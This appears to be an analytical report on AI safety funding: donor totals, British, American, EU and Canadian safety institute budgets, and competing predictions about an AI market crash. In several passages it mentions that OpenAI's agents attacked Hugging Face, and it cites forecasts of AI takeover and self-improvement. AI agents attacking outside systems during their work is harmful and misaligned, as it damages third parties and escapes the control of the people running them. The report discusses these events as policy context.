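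Weiss-Blatt's total depends heavily on what she counts. Her earlier summaries came to $500 million and $883 million. In a post copied to the web page *Test Information Space*, she explained that both left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, and that adding it raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Buterin donated this money to the institute in cryptocurrency in 2021. A gift to an endowment is different from money spent on research or campaigns, and counting both the endowment and the grants later made from it counts the same dollars twice.

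Weiss-Blatt's map is useful evidence that a few donors dominate the field, which the funders admit. It can't show that their money caused public distrust. Showing that would require evidence that opinion changed where the funded groups campaigned and not elsewhere. Also, much of the opposition to AI in 2026 was about electricity bills and water.

Other critics have inflated the totals much further. The Bull Moose Project said in a report, which Moynihan covered in the *New York Post*, that a network centred on Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion in public pledges. The first figure is so close to Coefficient's giving for all causes that it almost certainly includes malaria prevention and animal welfare. The second matches the February 2026 value of the Anthropic founders' pledge, which they hadn't paid or reserved for AI safety.

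Berger answered the broader charge by telling Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said Coefficient didn't have the same personal stakes as the companies and tried to stay on good terms with both sides. His main defence of private funding was that governments move slowly, their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and "you don't necessarily want [companies] regulating themselves".

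The investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates both his defence and the critics' concern. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation to which Coefficient had granted about $36.6 million in November 2025. According to TNW, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Berger told Smith that Redwood would not have existed without philanthropy. But Coefficient's main donors had also invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, so Redwood had a possible conflict of interest even if it did the work perfectly.

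*Who Funds the Watchdogs* raises the same problem with SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety policies, including Anthropic's. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. The article accepts that three downgrades suggest SaferAI's ratings "are not simply friendly", but objects that no regulator requires disclosure of such ties in AI safety, whereas a medical institute would have to disclose them even if its findings were critical. A disclosure rule would cost very little. If it also covered funders' shareholdings, grantees could estimate how much of their income would survive a crash.

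## Government funding for AI safety

A fall in AI share prices makes private donors poorer, but it doesn't directly reduce a government's safety budget. Ministers or legislators would have to decide to cut it, so public budgets are a good place to look for the effect of politics on safety funding. These budgets are small by government standards. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety exceeded the combined budgets of the main British and American institutes.

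Budget documents describe money at different stages. A president or minister requests it, Congress (in the United States) may authorise it and must appropriate it, and an agency spends it. Almost all published figures for AI safety are for money requested, planned or appropriated, rather than money spent.

### What governments have set aside

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has the largest of these budgets. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government promised £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute. The first yearly figures are in research plans that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) published in October 2025. The plans give AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. A footnote describes this as enough "to maintain current operations". With inflation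 at 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 16 per cent less than £66 million did in 2025/26. DSIT cautions that final spending may differ.

AISI also pays for outside research. The government announced £8.5 million for grants on the safety of AI in wider society in May 2024. A £5 million Challenge Fund followed in 2025, with up to £200,000 per project, according to the UK government. AISI says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants, but some of that comes from companies and foundations. Some of the grants may also come out of the £66 million, so adding the two could double-count money. The £66 million doesn't include AISI's priority access to public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion.

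The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 figure is a ceiling, because the statement that accompanied the spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. Counting the whole $55 million as safety funding would overstate the amount more than fivefold.

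The White House asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The $11.0 million figure is slightly higher than FedScoop's, perhaps because it includes other NIST money. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14 per cent. A House draft gave the laboratories slightly less than the White House requested, and an increase of that size for CAISI would have to come out of other laboratory work.

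Congress often ignores such requests. The administration wanted to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 57 per cent in 2026, but legislators provided $8.8 billion, slightly less than the previous year's $9.1 billion (FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*). Congress has also ignored requests for more safety money. President Biden's 2025 budget asked for $65 million for the Commerce Department's work on AI, including the safety institute, but the institute got $10 million again.

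The NSF has no budget line for AI safety. Its clearest safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, announced $10.9 million in grants to universities in October 2023. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid part of this. The government's share was therefore less than $10.9 million, and the programme could have shrunk if the couple whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy had become less wealthy.

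The European Union's AI Office opened in 2024 with about €46.5 million that the Commission had moved from other budgets. It enforces rules on general-purpose AI models but also promotes AI in Europe, and only one of its units deals mainly with safety. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help in assessing dangers such as loss of control and biological weapons. That figure is a better guide to its safety spending than the €46.5 million.

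Canada promised C$50 million over five years in its April 2024 budget and opened a safety institute that November. The institute stayed open after the prime minister changed in March 2025, although Evan Solomon, the new AI minister, wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

| Body | Period | Amount | Status | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce, later AISI | From 2023 | £100m | Promised | Start-up money; no yearly breakdown |
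| AISI | 2025/26 | £66m | Planned | Testing and research; computing is extra |
| AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m a year | Planned | The same |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10m a year | Appropriated | Testing and technical standards |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2027 | $28m | Requested | Testing, and promotion of American AI |
| NSF safety programme | 2023 | $10.9m | Awarded | University research, partly with private money |
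| EU AI Office | From 2024 | €46.5m | Initial budget | Enforcement, promotion and safety |
| Canadian safety institute | Five years from 2024 | C$50m | Promised | Research and testing |

### The new names of 2025

Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. If officials had concluded that AI was overhyped, the renaming would have been a convenient time to cut the institutes' budgets too.

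Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute on 14 February. It would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and presented the move as part of the government's plan for economic growth. In June, the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

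A change of government explains the American decision well but the British one badly. The new American name came less than five months after Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on AI safety. In Britain, Labour had won power the previous July after promising binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, so its election should have led to more emphasis on safety. Kyle may have been responding to the American election instead. Three days before his announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

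In Britain, the timing also fits a market fall, since Kyle spoke only 18 days after the DeepSeek sell-off. But he was putting AI at the centre of a growth plan, which a minister disappointed by the technology would be unlikely to do. The timing fits less well in the United States, where shares had recovered most of their spring losses by June.

Funding for the American and British institutes barely changed when they were renamed. Congress gave the American institute $10 million a year under both names. Britain's planned funding falls from £66 million to £60 million, but both figures are for years that began after the name change.

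An agency can lose much of its influence while its budget stays steady. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and in June stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI kept testing models, but it played only a marginal part in the government's decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. In their safety documents for those models and GPT-5.6, Anthropic and OpenAI credited AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. Some of that difference is probably because AISI has more than three times as many staff. Transformer also puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which looks like an underestimate, since AISI's £60 million is nearly eight times CAISI's $10 million at $1.30 to the pound.

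By autumn, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head (Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*). The article appears to be a rewrite of someone else's reporting, so its details should be treated with caution. It claims that staff now report informally to a White House office, which, if true, would affect the quality of testing more than a few million dollars more or less in funding.

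Paul Christiano was the institute's head of safety from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. Since leaving that post, he has said in public lectures that he sees a high risk of AI systems taking control from people within three years. The institute's appropriation did not change while he held the post. An agency can evidently employ people who think the danger is extreme without persuading Congress to increase its funding.

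### Did the Hugging Face attack bring more money?

In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told a House hearing that CAISI should focus on standards. In July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, he told another hearing that CAISI needed more resources to recruit people who could test models, since they can easily earn more at private companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Kratsios that the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that CAISI would eventually need about $100 million a year.

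This is the closest recorded case to officials asking for safety money because of something an AI system did, but the timing weakens the connection. The White House had asked for $28 million by mid-June, a month before the attack, and Obernolte had already proposed the $100 million. On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved his bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment at that meeting to raise the sum to $100 million because of the extra work ahead, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it.

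The attack may still have made the larger sum easier to defend. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that, by 24 November, the bill Republicans hoped to pass offered $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Its headline describes the bill as an attempt to lock in weak regulation before Democrats take over the House on 3 January. If that is right, the extra money for testing may be partly a concession to win votes for lighter rules. The bill would also only authorise the money, and the NSF's appropriations after 2002 fell far short of the amounts authorised.

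Officials justified safety spending in large part on commercial grounds. Gates and Szakal list American AI's "marketplace dominance" among the aims of the $28 million request, along with tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The British government justified its Challenge Fund partly by saying that safer AI would increase public trust and remove barriers to adoption. Such funding depends on belief in AI's economic promise as well as its dangers, so a government that stopped believing in the promise might lose half of its case for the spending.

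| Change | Capability news | Change of government | AI shares | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute renamed, February 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | Labour in July 2024; Trump in January 2025 | Sharp fall in late January | Security and growth |
| American institute renamed, June 2025 | Several new reasoning models | Trump in January 2025 | Mostly recovered from a spring fall | Innovation and standards |
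| British plan drops from £66m to £60m a year, published October 2025 | GPT-5 in August | None since the previous change | Near record highs | Maintaining current operations |
| American request for $28m, by June 2026 | Models with stronger cyber skills | None | Fall by March, records by May | Competition and security threats |
| American bill rises from $20m to $100m a year, June to November 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Democrats won Congress in November | Sharp falls in September and November | More work, and the attack |

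Share prices aren't among the reasons given, but that is weak evidence that they had no influence, because an official who thought AI was overhyped could just not ask for an increase. The planned British reduction is more informative because it came while investors were enthusiastic. A boom in AI shares evidently doesn't guarantee growing safety budgets.

Five changes are too few to separate the effects of three causes that so often occurred together. CAISI's appropriations help even less, because they stayed at $10 million for three years and so give no evidence of what would change them. The cases show that governments don't always cut safety money when AI shares fall, but there are too few to tell whether a fall makes cuts somewhat more likely. None of these governments has yet set a safety budget after a real AI crash.

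### The Super Intelligence Force and Congress after the midterms

The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force that Trump set up in early October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It had 120 days to assess the risks of AI and what responsibility the federal government should take for them, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump said the task force would consult religious groups, consumers and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

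The Force's charter suggests that the report is unlikely to call for a large public programme. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* describes a charter that leaves industry mainly responsible for managing risk and asks for ways to strengthen the government's response under its existing powers. Clayton emphasised that "the risk of not being first is high". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and a member of the Force, had called AI leaders' warnings about threats to human existence alarmist. Hashim and Irwin reported that Emil Michael, one of the Force's vice chairs, got the job of setting up its incident-reporting system.

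None of these accounts mentions a budget for the Force. Its functions could later pass to a government agency, which would need money for them. The 120 days, counted from 4 October, end on 1 February 2027, which is also the legal deadline for the president's next budget request. The report will therefore probably arrive too late to shape that request, though Congress could use it when deciding appropriations later in the year.

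When the market fell in November 2026, the federal budget for fiscal 2027 was still unfinished. Congress had not passed any regular spending bill by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October. A stopgap law kept military construction funding at roughly 2026 levels until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), and such laws usually treat other agencies the same way. So CAISI was probably still running on about $10 million a year, whatever legislators thought of the market's fall.

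The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five spending bills on 12 November, a week after the worst of the post-election selling. The bills would keep the NSF at $8.8 billion and give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. These amounts don't suggest a retreat from research, but the summary doesn't give CAISI's share.

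Other proposals would expand the government's role without naming a sum. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before release. A review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary reviews. If the bill passed, spending on safety tests could rise a great deal without appearing in any published figures, because the NSA's budget is secret.

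Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the incoming Democratic majorities had so far promised mainly investigations. Some future committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected Democrats to press for rules on advanced models and data centres, but thought divided government made it uncertain whether any law would pass.

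Falling share prices may have led the government to help the AI industry instead. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that the White House loosened rules faster as investors sold AI shares in November. Their main example is a bill that would make it easier to build energy projects for data centres. Senators had already introduced it in September, so it is poor evidence of a response to the fall. On 12 November the White House called for limits on companies' liability for cyberattacks, which fits their timing better but could just as easily have been a response to the Hugging Face attack.

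### Safety money and other public money for AI

Governments were planning to spend far more on building and using AI than on making it safe. The table compares the safety budgets with a larger programme in each place.

| Place | Safety money | Larger programme | Safety as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £240m over four years | £2bn AI action plan, which includes it | 12% |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | C$2.4bn AI package, which includes it | 2% |
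| European Union | €46.5m for the AI Office | €20bn planned for very large AI computing centres, partly private | 0.2% |
| United States | $28m requested for CAISI | $46bn requested for government-owned AI infrastructure | 0.06% |

The British sums are the easiest to compare because both come from the same spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The action plan also includes up to £500 million for a unit to develop Britain's own AI industry, about twice what AISI will get. The American infrastructure money is part of a special defence package, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, and Congress had not approved it. The US government also promised $5 billion in July for the use of AI in scientific research, while it expected federal research funding as a whole to fall (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost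 AI in government-backed scientific research*).

These shares somewhat understate the safety effort, because safety researchers can also use public computers, as AISI's do. Intelligence agencies may also test models with money that outsiders can't count. But tripling CAISI's 2026 appropriation would have cost $20 million, less than one-thousandth of the infrastructure request, so a shortage of public money can't be the main reason Congress had not done it.

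## Competing predictions about what an AI crash would do

Anyone predicting how a real AI crash would affect safety work has to make assumptions about how donors, voters and politicians behave. Some people expect a crash to set AI safety back, and others expect it to give campaigners their best chance of strict laws. A third group thinks its main effect would be on who owns the computers and who protects the workers. AI may also advance so fast that a crash makes little difference.

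### A crash would hurt AI safety

Since at least 2024, some people in the safety field have warned that an AI crash could damage it much as the cryptocurrency crash did in 2022, though probably less severely. Their argument has four premises:

1. Donors to AI safety hold much of their wealth in AI shares, or in other shares that would fall at the same time.
2. Donors who lose wealth give less.
3. The public would take a crash as proof that AI was overhyped, and people who had warned of its dangers would look foolish.
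4. Politicians would feel less urgency and would neglect safety laws for some years.

Some conclude that in an AI crash, safety organisations would lose money and influence at the same time. Cancelled projects and hostile press coverage would also lower morale, and the field could then lose more people and support.

The premises about money are the strongest. The main funders are exposed to AI valuations, though outsiders can't calculate how much, and Open Philanthropy gave less than it had planned when its donors' wealth fell in 2022.

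The premise about reputation is weaker because it assumes that people would confuse the price of AI companies with the abilities of their systems. In early 2026, most Americans who thought companies were investing too much did not think AI was progressing more slowly than they had expected. Many warnings now rest on events such as the Hugging Face attack, which would be just as worrying after a crash. But after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks dismissed predictions of a rapid take-off even though there had been no crash. A politician who already doubts the danger would probably use a crash as another reason to ignore it.

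People who make this argument don't claim that the public would be right. If AI shares halved, a reasonable person might push back their estimate of when transformative AI will arrive by a couple of years, which is little reason to stop preparing for it. A slowdown would also give safety researchers more time, though they would have less money.

FTX's collapse is the closest parallel for the loss of donors, and the 1966 ALPAC report is the closest for the loss of reputation. After that report, people mostly remembered that machine translation had failed. Nuclear power is a counterexample, since spending on reactor safety research grew for several years after reactor orders collapsed.

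### A crash would help campaigners

The campaigner Remmelt (2025), in *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, called preparing for a crash "our best bet". The argument is as follows:

1. A crash would leave AI companies short of money and distract their executives.
2. Journalists would turn against companies they had admired, and the public would be angry about wasted money and reckless harm.
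3. Groups that already object to AI, such as artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists and families targeted by deepfakes, could campaign together.

For a short time, the companies would then be too weak to block binding limits on AI.

Remmelt agrees with the pessimists about reputation and expects people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash. Remmelt proposes funding a movement outside the safety field, led by experienced organisers and willing to use civil disobedience. Such a movement would probably gain support by talking about harms people already feel, so the laws it won might do little about loss of control.

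There is good evidence that people are angry. Brian Merchant told Hendrix that the anger at technology executives was greater than any he had seen in more than 15 years of reporting. But it didn't take a crash to make people angry. In an NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, taken before the sharpest falls in AI shares, more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterms said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

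Remmelt also considered waiting for a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to alarm people, but thought this too risky. Nobody can plan for such an accident, and a system able to cause a convincing one would already be dangerous. The Hugging Face attack has since shown that an accident can draw politicians' attention without an AI crash.

Commenters mostly disputed the premise that the companies would be weak. Karthik Tadepalli replied that the American government would support them, partly because of competition with China. He saw no reason to expect a crash if the government would cover whatever they needed. Remmelt disagreed, but promised to reconsider if military contracts grew or if the government offered support on the scale of the CHIPS Act, which supports the American chip industry and which Remmelt put at $280 billion.

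By December 2026, the evidence on that test was mixed. The Pentagon had awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2025, according to Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025). The White House had requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, but that was about a sixth of Remmelt's figure, and Congress had not approved it.

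The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the rescue has already begun. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists direct investment in AI companies, tax credits for data centres and sales deals that American officials arrange with other countries. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's term "covert bailout" for help through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition, as opposed to an overt bailout, which uses cash or loan guarantees. Calling ordinary industrial policy a bailout stretches the word, but the distinction is useful because a government could refuse failing companies cash and still help them a great deal.

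Politicians who promise to refuse a bailout may not keep that promise in a crisis. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff planned a resolution against rescuing AI companies. It notes that a similar House resolution from Waters and Casar would not have the force of law. In 2023, under pressure from investors, the Biden administration protected depositors at the failed Silicon Valley Bank. The Revolving Door Project says this was almost certainly the fastest major federal bailout in history.

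In November 2026, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports that the company's value rose by nearly a trillion dollars on the day Huang returned, and that the former labour secretary Robert Reich said Nvidia had "officially been deemed too big to fail". Lobbying a board costs taxpayers nothing, so this is weak evidence that Trump would spend public money on a rescue, but it does show that he would intervene personally to help a leading AI company.

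Another objection, from a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, was that AI companies can quickly cut spending on training, while existing data centres will keep running. A crash would therefore create a glut of cheap computing, which might make up for much of the companies' lost funding. Remmelt accepted the point but worried that researchers no longer under pressure to release products might use the cheap computing to invent more efficient kinds of AI. A crash could then weaken the companies and still speed up some of the research that campaigners fear.

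Other commenters expected technology giants to buy failing AI developers, for example with Microsoft absorbing OpenAI. Remmelt thought this plausible but expected one failure to cause others, because the whole industry depends on investors believing in future returns.

The closest historical parallel is 2002, when the Enron scandal weakened business lobbies and helped pass a stalled campaign finance bill. Campaigners had bills ready at the time. When a reader complained that Remmelt's post didn't explain how to take advantage of a crash, Remmelt promised a summary of the organisers' plan within a month.

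### A crash would redirect policy

Asad Ramzanali has published the most detailed plan for what Congress should do after a crash. He was a White House science official under President Biden and now directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group. He said in Washington Monthly's *Get Ready for the AI Crash* (2026) that he began his research without assuming there was a bubble.

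Ramzanali (2026) argues in *After the AI Crash* that legislators should design ambitious reforms now, because Congress passes hasty, inadequate laws when unprepared. His premise is that companies are investing trillions of dollars based on tens of billions in revenue, and he warns that a crash could bankrupt data centres and put many people out of work. Revenue has grown quickly since he wrote, which makes a crash less certain but doesn't affect his argument for preparing.

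He distinguishes two kinds of crash. In a sectoral bust like the one in 2000, AI companies stop building, lay off workers and cut research, and most of the harm stays within the industry. In an economy-wide crash like the one in 2008, lenders lose money and so lend less to unrelated businesses. Pension funds and life insurers could also lose money, because they supply much of the private credit behind data centres. He cites an estimate that a fall as severe as the dot-com crash could erase more than $20 trillion of American household wealth.

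His main proposals are:

- Government laboratories would buy bankrupt data centres cheaply and run them as a "public cloud" for researchers.
- Congress would fund AI research in areas such as medicine and weather forecasting if companies stopped paying for it.
- Unemployment insurance would pay more, last longer and cover gig workers.
- A Digital Works Progress Administration, named after a jobs programme of the 1930s, would hire unemployed programmers and designers to work for governments.
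- AI developers could no longer own data centres or chip businesses. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud, and Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in AI developers.
- A new agency would regulate AI and digital markets.

Ramzanali opposes bailouts, but if the government does help companies, he wants the public to get something in return, such as shares. Waters and Casar's resolution takes a similar position. It would send failing AI companies to bankruptcy court, make executives return their gains and give workers a safety net, according to *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026).

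The public cloud depends on the government finding bargains. By Ramzanali's own figures, the hyperscalers have more than $350 billion in cash and assets they can easily sell, so they could outbid the government. AI chips also wear out or become outdated. If they last about three years, as Remmelt assumed, a long bankruptcy case and a slow vote in Congress could take up much of that time.

The plan might do little for AI safety even if Congress adopted all of it. None of its eight main headings is about testing AI for dangerous abilities, and Ramzanali deliberately focuses on financial crises rather than security incidents. The new agency could take up safety. Safety researchers could use the public cloud, but so could researchers who want to make AI more capable.

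Political support is also uncertain. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, told Hendrix that reformers were "not well-placed" to make the necessary changes, although they could prepare for them. She would start with antitrust enforcement against the cloud companies. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, spoke at a Vanderbilt event where Ramzanali discussed his plan. But Blackburn called for a single national rulebook and American dominance in AI, according to Vanderbilt Law School, so her appearance was not an endorsement of his plan.

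Ramzanali takes several of his ideas from the 1930s, when Congress separated ordinary banks from investment banks and President Franklin Roosevelt set up the original jobs programme. Those reforms came during a depression that left about a quarter of American workers unemployed. The dot-com crash led to a narrower law on company accounts, so a crash confined to one sector may not create enough political pressure for his plan.

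Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, expects a crash to push American AI companies towards military work. It argues that language models have plateaued and that companies can't earn enough from consumers, so they would raise prices and seek dependable government contracts. Chinese developers would then win customers in much of the rest of the world with cheap open models. The United States might respond with tighter export controls, and the two countries' AI rules would diverge further.

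The claim of a plateau is wrong as of late 2026, according to the main capability measures. But the prediction could still hold without a plateau, because a company that loses its investors for purely financial reasons will also want a reliable customer. Clean energy is a good parallel, since cheap Chinese solar panels took over the market while American start-ups failed. For safety, the main worries are that military secrecy would make independent testing harder and that rivalry would make international agreements less likely.

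### Fast progress could matter more than a crash

All these predictions assume that a crash would have time to affect AI development. There is a case for thinking that it would not:

1. AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR tentatively found at Anthropic.
2. This could lead in 2027 to AI that improves itself with little human help.
3. A crash would take longer than that to slow development, because existing data centres would keep running.

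If so, AI's abilities would determine the outcome before share prices could. Companies might earn enough to justify their valuations, or a disaster might force governments to act. It might also be too late for money or laws to help.

Several prominent forecasters moved their AI forecasts earlier because of METR's November report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects AI to start improving itself explosively in 2027. Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz takes both possibilities seriously but thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much. He advises readers to prepare both for a chaotic 2027 and for life to look mostly normal in 2029.

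Self-improvement in 2027 is the premise with the least support. METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled applies to well-specified tasks, and when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Research could stay twice as fast for years while people still choose what to study and check the results.

The closest parallel is late 2022, when ChatGPT's launch changed interest in AI more than FTX's bankruptcy did. The parallel is loose because that crash was in cryptocurrency and did not affect the companies building AI.

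Mowshowitz also expects that if 2027 passes without a transformation, some people will declare the forecasters discredited and then dismiss every concern about AI safety. He compares this with the 2016 American election, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance while others were 99 per cent sure that Hillary Clinton would win. In Mowshowitz's view, Silver should have lost only a little credibility if Clinton had won.

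A simple calculation supports him. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will transform the world in 2027, another gives 1 per cent, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to understand AI better. If nothing happens, the chance that the more worried forecaster is the better guide should fall from 50 per cent to

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.99) ≈ 41 per cent

If that forecaster had given a 90 per cent chance, it should fall to about 9 per cent. Observers should therefore judge forecasters by how confident they were, which is easier when forecasters publish probabilities rather than a single date.

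Mowshowitz is less convincing when he says that worried forecasters have been "shockingly accurate" and their critics continually wrong. The influential forecasts that Naam checked, for example, were too high. But Mowshowitz's warning would still matter in a crash. If AI shares collapsed in the same year that the boldest forecasts failed, a politician could cite both as evidence of hype, although neither would show that the systems were safe.

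### How to test the predictions

The table shows what each prediction implies for the year after a crash.

| Prediction | What should happen within a year | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A crash hurts safety | Funders with large AI holdings cut grants more than others; fewer people worry about AI; sponsors drop safety bills | Grants hold up and worry stays high |
| A crash helps campaigners | AI companies spend less on lobbying; a binding limit on AI passes despite their opposition | The government rescues the companies, or new laws cover only finance |
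| A crash leads to Ramzanali's reforms | Congress pays for public data centres and expands unemployment insurance | Private buyers take the data centres, and Congress passes only disclosure rules |
| A crash pushes AI towards the military | Defence contracts supply more of American AI companies' revenue; Chinese models gain users in poorer countries | Companies recover by selling to businesses and consumers |
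| Fast progress matters more | AI keeps improving quickly despite the crash; new laws respond to incidents and not to investors' losses | Progress slows as companies cut training |

November's market fall may become the first real test of these predictions. Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in a single week, and that a fund of chip makers' shares stood 42 per cent below its summer peak. But Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so any AI law passed that year might result more from the election than from the market fall. Members who kept their seats would provide a better test of the market's effect, especially if they began to support safety bills they had opposed before the fall, or abandoned bills they had sponsored.
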